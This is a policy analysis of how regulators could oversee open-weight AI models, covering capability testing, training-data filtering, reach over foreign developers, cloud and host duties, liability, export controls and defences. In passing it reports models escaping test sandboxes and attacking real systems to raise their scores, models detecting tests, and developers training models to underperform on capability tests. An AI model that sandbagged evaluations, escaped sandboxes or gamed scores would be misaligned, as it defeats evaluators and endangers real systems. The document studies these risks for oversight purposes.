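An ordinary safety test can make an open model look safer than it is, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to answer it. Developers can better estimate the risk by making a version without safeguards, training it for the harmful task under secure conditions, and measuring what it can do.

As a test, OpenAI tried to make its gpt-oss models more dangerous before it published them. Bengio and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's account, the modified versions did not reach the company's High thresholds. This is much stronger evidence than a list of refusals, but it depends on how hard OpenAI's staff tried, and attackers may later have better data, tools or training methods. A regulator could ask a second team to repeat the work before the weights are published.

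A developer may still argue, as Google's framework allows, that a release adds little danger beyond what is already available. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. A regulator could limit this by measuring each release against a fixed baseline, such as the models available at the start of the year, so that each new model did not loosen the standard.

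### Filtering the training data

Developers can remove hazardous material, such as detailed information about dangerous viruses, from the training data. This is more reliable than adding a safeguard that users can remove. Bengio and colleagues report that this filtering can be 10 times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after training. Methods that try to make a trained model forget have done worse, because they often hide the knowledge without erasing it.

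Tse and colleagues report that filtering caused no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, while Bengio and colleagues warn that it may reduce useful abilities. Both could be right, since a model that knows less about viruses might still write good software but be less helpful to a vaccine researcher.

Filtering has other limits. The main study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, used models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open models. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example by connecting it to a search tool. Filtering is also likely to work better for biology than for hacking, because attacking software takes similar skills to writing and repairing it.

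Filtering is nonetheless the most promising of these measures for a regulator concerned with what happens after release, because its effect stays in the weights. The regulator would have to act early, since the developer needs to filter the data before the main training run begins.

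## How could oversight reach small, foreign and unwilling developers?

Suppose a laboratory with 40 employees, in a country with no frontier AI law, trains a model using 5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the compute thresholds in both American and EU law. The laboratory has no office, revenue or bank account in the United States or the EU. It publishes the weights, and within days outside testers find that the model can break into well-defended company networks with little human help.

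Parts of this may already have happened. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee, both under Republican chairmen, cited an American developer's claim that the newest open-weight model from China's Z.ai could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

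The laboratory in the example escapes oversight because legal definitions leave out its model, and even a broader law would be hard to enforce against it. Legislators can broaden the definitions, but enforcement usually requires authority over a party within their jurisdiction, such as a cloud provider, a download site or a business that uses the model.

### How far do the laws reach abroad?

The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that put a model on the European market. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, that includes offering the weights to Europeans through a public repository. A foreign developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU who answers to the AI Office. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they count as systemic-risk models, so the laboratory would need a representative only if the Commission designated its model as one.

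A developer can try to stay outside the Act by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider, which gives the Commission a local company to regulate.

California's S.B. 53 defines a frontier developer without mentioning location. Alibaba's annual revenue is far above the law's $500 million threshold, so it would count as a large frontier developer if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. But an American court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has a sufficient connection to the state. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts could not hear a claim against an English manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there, because the company had not aimed its business at the state. A laboratory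 that releases model weights worldwide for free could make a similar argument, but that argument would be harder for one that sells subscriptions to Californians.

Even a successful case against a foreign developer may achieve little, because courts generally don't enforce another country's penalties. A regulator can collect a fine only from assets within its reach. Otherwise it has to rely on the developer's need for local customers, app stores or investors. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the companies behind it claimed that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores that week, but people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's model weights.

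### What China requires of its developers

The most direct way to reach Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI is through the Chinese government, which can inspect their offices and question their staff. So far it has regulated public AI services more tightly than model development. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that regulators still focus mainly on whether AI output follows state content rules, and that laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation.

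In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said the frontier rules don't require regular adversarial testing and rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

Official guidance puts more emphasis on severe risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the second edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework was the country's first authoritative discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in 2026. It warns that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve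 their scores.

The guidance isn't binding. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. China is introducing firmer rules for AI agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a policy issued in May 2026 requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

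Companies' own promises have been weak. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of a domestic set of safety commitments. Z.ai has since co-written the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues, which recommends full access for auditors and new tests after any material change to a model. The framework bases the level of scrutiny on how a model compares with the leading closed models, so one well behind them needs only a simplified evaluation. That could be too lenient for a model that is dangerous despite trailing the leaders. The framework also has fixed red lines, but it is voluntary.

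### Duties triggered by capability

A capability trigger would apply to any developer, regardless of size or spending, whose model passes a defined test of dangerous ability, such as a simulated attack on a company network. Mehta proposes tightening controls as soon as a model crosses a threshold announced in advance, while sparing small and open-source projects from heavy compliance. Tse and colleagues would set the threshold lower for open-weight models because attackers can remove the safeguards from these models.

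The American AI Security Act, introduced in the US House on 10 November, would have the government review models for dangerous capabilities before release. MeriTalk reports that the National Security Agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether a covered model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead with the release if the government missed its deadline. How far the bill would reach small developers depends on which models it covers.

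A capability trigger is circular, because nobody knows whether a model is covered until someone has tested it. Because thorough testing is expensive, a workable law would require it only for models that did well on a cheap screening test. A developer could still test carelessly, or train its model to do badly. Independent testers can counter this by fine-tuning the model to reveal what it can do.

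### A light duty for every developer

A short notification from every developer above a compute threshold would help a regulator decide which models to screen. The threshold could be 10^23 training operations, which Gomes notes the European Commission already uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A training run of that size costs about $140,000 at $2 an hour for each chip, so most hobbyists would be exempt.

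A month before release, the developer would report how much computing power it had used, which dangerous abilities it had tested for, and whether it planned to publish the weights. The regulator would designate a few models for heavier duties. If 500 developers each spent 20 hours on the form, the whole industry would spend 10,000 hours, about a year's work for five or six full-time employees.

False answers would be hard to detect, but a developer's failure to file the form would be easy to spot once the model's weights were public. The duty would reach small developers at home and foreign ones that want customers or a good reputation, but a developer that wanted neither could ignore it.

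### Checks by cloud providers

Many small laboratories rent their chips, so a law could reach them by requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of large customers, keep records and report very large training runs. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 included duties for computing providers, as CSIS points out, but S.B. 53 covers only developers. A bill described in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) would help American cloud companies flag suspicious use of advanced chips and report misuse. The idea has support in China too, where an industry alliance treats cloud providers as key to governing AI agents, according to AI Safety in China.

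Training the model in the example would take about 10,000 chips two weeks and cost roughly $7 million. A provider would notice an order that large, but couldn't tell from chip-hours alone whether the customer was building something dangerous. The regulator would mainly use the provider's report to decide whom to question.

These checks take up providers' staff time and reduce customers' privacy somewhat. A developer can avoid them by splitting the work between providers, using a shell company, or renting in a country with no such rule. Identity checks remain useful after an open model is released, because an attacker who rents chips to run a large one may leave a payment record, though a careful attacker could use stolen accounts.

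### Duties on model hosts and commercial deployers

Only a few websites host most of the popular open models, and their operators want to stay in business. Tse and colleagues see these sites as a natural place for access controls once a developer has given up its own. A law could require a host to check the identity of anyone who downloads a designated model, remove copies without safeguards, or hold a new model for two weeks while government testers screen it. Hugging Face had more than two million public models in 2025, according to Gomes, so the rules would have to target a small group of models. A developer could publish on its own website instead, but would probably reach fewer people.

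Businesses that build products on a foreign model usually have local offices and revenue, so a regulator could require them to test the model, record where it came from and install corrected versions. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that the developer of Cursor, a coding tool, built its main model on one from Moonshot. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a milder plan that would only require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would show where the models are used, but not whether they are safe.

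Testing would cost each business money, and some would avoid it by hiding a model's origin or not checking it. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing the source. Criminals would ignore these duties. But the duties could put pressure on a developer that wants business customers, and that pressure may grow. The committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which would give the developers foreign revenue that they could lose.

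### Civil liability

Civil liability lets people harmed by a model sue those responsible. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone claiming for death, injury or property damage must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

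Liability requires few government inspectors and reaches companies of any size, but it works best against those with local assets. If a laboratory has $20 million and contributes to an attack that causes $1 billion in damage, the victims can recover at most 2% of their losses from it. Compulsory insurance would help victims recover more from developers inside the country. Victims would also have to show that the developer was responsible for a crime someone else committed with a modified copy of its model, which could take years in court. The threat of lawsuits might discourage careful developers from publishing useful models.

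### Procurement bans

The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), introduced in the US House on 1 October 2026, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices. MeriTalk reports that it would also stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on those models. The House committees' November report recommends also banning the models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

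A ban would deny agencies some cheap and capable models, but delaying it could cost more. The Homeland Security Committee points to the $5 billion programme that Congress funded to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American networks. Suppliers could breach a ban if they failed to trace the origin of a renamed model.

The bill uses the wrong criterion for safety oversight, because it would exclude a carefully tested Chinese model and allow an untested one from another country. If governments bought only software whose underlying models had passed an independent safety test, foreign developers would have a reason to cooperate.

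### Chip export controls

Export controls apply to companies that sell or rent out advanced chips, so they can slow a foreign developer without its consent. They are a blunt form of oversight because they limit a developer's computing power regardless of what it does to make its models safe. Z.ai is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology, yet it has produced some of the most capable open-weight models.

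Export controls on chips work better against the largest training runs than against efficient ones. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before US authorities broke it up. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to train the model in the example in under a month. Developers have also rented restricted chips through data centres abroad. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address this, and that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

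These controls reduce American chipmakers' sales and may also reduce safety. Several people told the Asia Society that chip restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing. They have an interest in saying so, and more chips would not guarantee more tests. But the US could offer chips on condition that the buyer accepts outside testing. It could also bargain with removal from the Entity List, which the Asia Society found was the goodwill gesture people in China requested most.

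### Government testing after release

Governments already test open-weight models after release, which they can do without the developer's permission. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July the center judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, comparable to an American model about six months older.

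Testing published models costs far less than supervising every developer, but testers need skilled staff, computing power and secure facilities. According to The Standard, researchers told Reuters that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a test sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. Models may also detect the tests. The results come too late to stop publication, but they can trigger designation, serve as a warning to businesses and show defenders what to prepare for.

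### The example under each instrument

The table assumes that the US and the EU have adopted all of these instruments.

| Instrument | Before the laboratory publishes | After it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Covers the model, but the laboratory can ignore it | Allows designation once others have tested the model |
| Light duty for everyone | The laboratory doesn't file | The missing form is easy to prove, but a fine is hard to collect |
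| Cloud-provider checks | Help only if it rents from a covered provider | May identify some attackers who rent computing power |
| Duties on hosts | Can delay publication on major sites | Remove official and unsafe copies, but not private ones |
| Duties on deployers | Little effect | Local businesses test the model or stop using it |
| Civil liability | Little deterrence | Victims may recover money from local businesses, but probably not from the laboratory |
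| Procurement ban | Little effect | Keeps the model out of government software, but doesn't stop attacks on it |
| Chip export controls | May delay training | No effect on existing copies |
| Government testing | Only if the laboratory agrees | Identifies the danger and alerts defenders |

A waiting period at the major hosts, combined with fast government screening, has the best chance of preventing publication. It would work if the laboratory wanted the audience those sites provide and had not already shared the weights elsewhere. None of these instruments could reliably stop a laboratory that was determined to publish.

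### Would strict rules push AI development elsewhere?

Critics argue that strict rules at home would push users and developers to places with weaker rules. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) relays CNBC's suggestion that such restrictions may help Chinese competitors. Foreign customers who lose access to an American service can switch to a Chinese model that they run themselves.

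The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026) reports that US policymakers considered proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models after Moonshot released Kimi K3. An American ban on publishing weights would bind American developers, but Moonshot could continue to publish in China.

The displacement objection is weaker against modest safety duties than against sudden bans. The June order cut off customers, while a duty to test a model or report an incident lets the developer keep serving them. A company that moves its headquarters must still follow the EU's rules if it wants to sell in the EU, and it would also have to find new staff, chips and power. OpenAI and Anthropic remain in San Francisco almost a year after S.B. 53 took effect, although that law is too light to be much of a test. The risk of displacement is a good reason to base duties on where a developer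 offers its model, and to avoid restrictions that do little for safety.

### Strengthening defences

Some dangerous models will get past oversight, so governments also need to make attacks less likely to succeed. For example, no attacker can exploit a repaired software flaw, whichever model they use. In Tse and colleagues' framework, the acceptable risk of a release depends partly on how well society can withstand and recover from misuse.

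An attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. The Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. A new legal duty on DeepSeek could not have disabled copies of its model already in circulation, but stronger security at the banks might have limited the damage.

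The proposed funding is modest. MeriTalk reports that a US Senate proposal would give the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, about $2.68 billion for fiscal year 2027, an increase of $77 million, with at least $5 million for AI-enabled security testing. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) included support for the people who maintain critical open-source software, who often have few resources. Governments could also give hospitals, utilities and local authorities early access to the best closed models.

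Open models can help defenders too. According to The Standard, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work.

Defence is harder in biology than in software. A software company can release a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and produce. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop some attackers earlier, but only if nearly every supplier takes part, because attackers can order from any supplier that doesn't screen.
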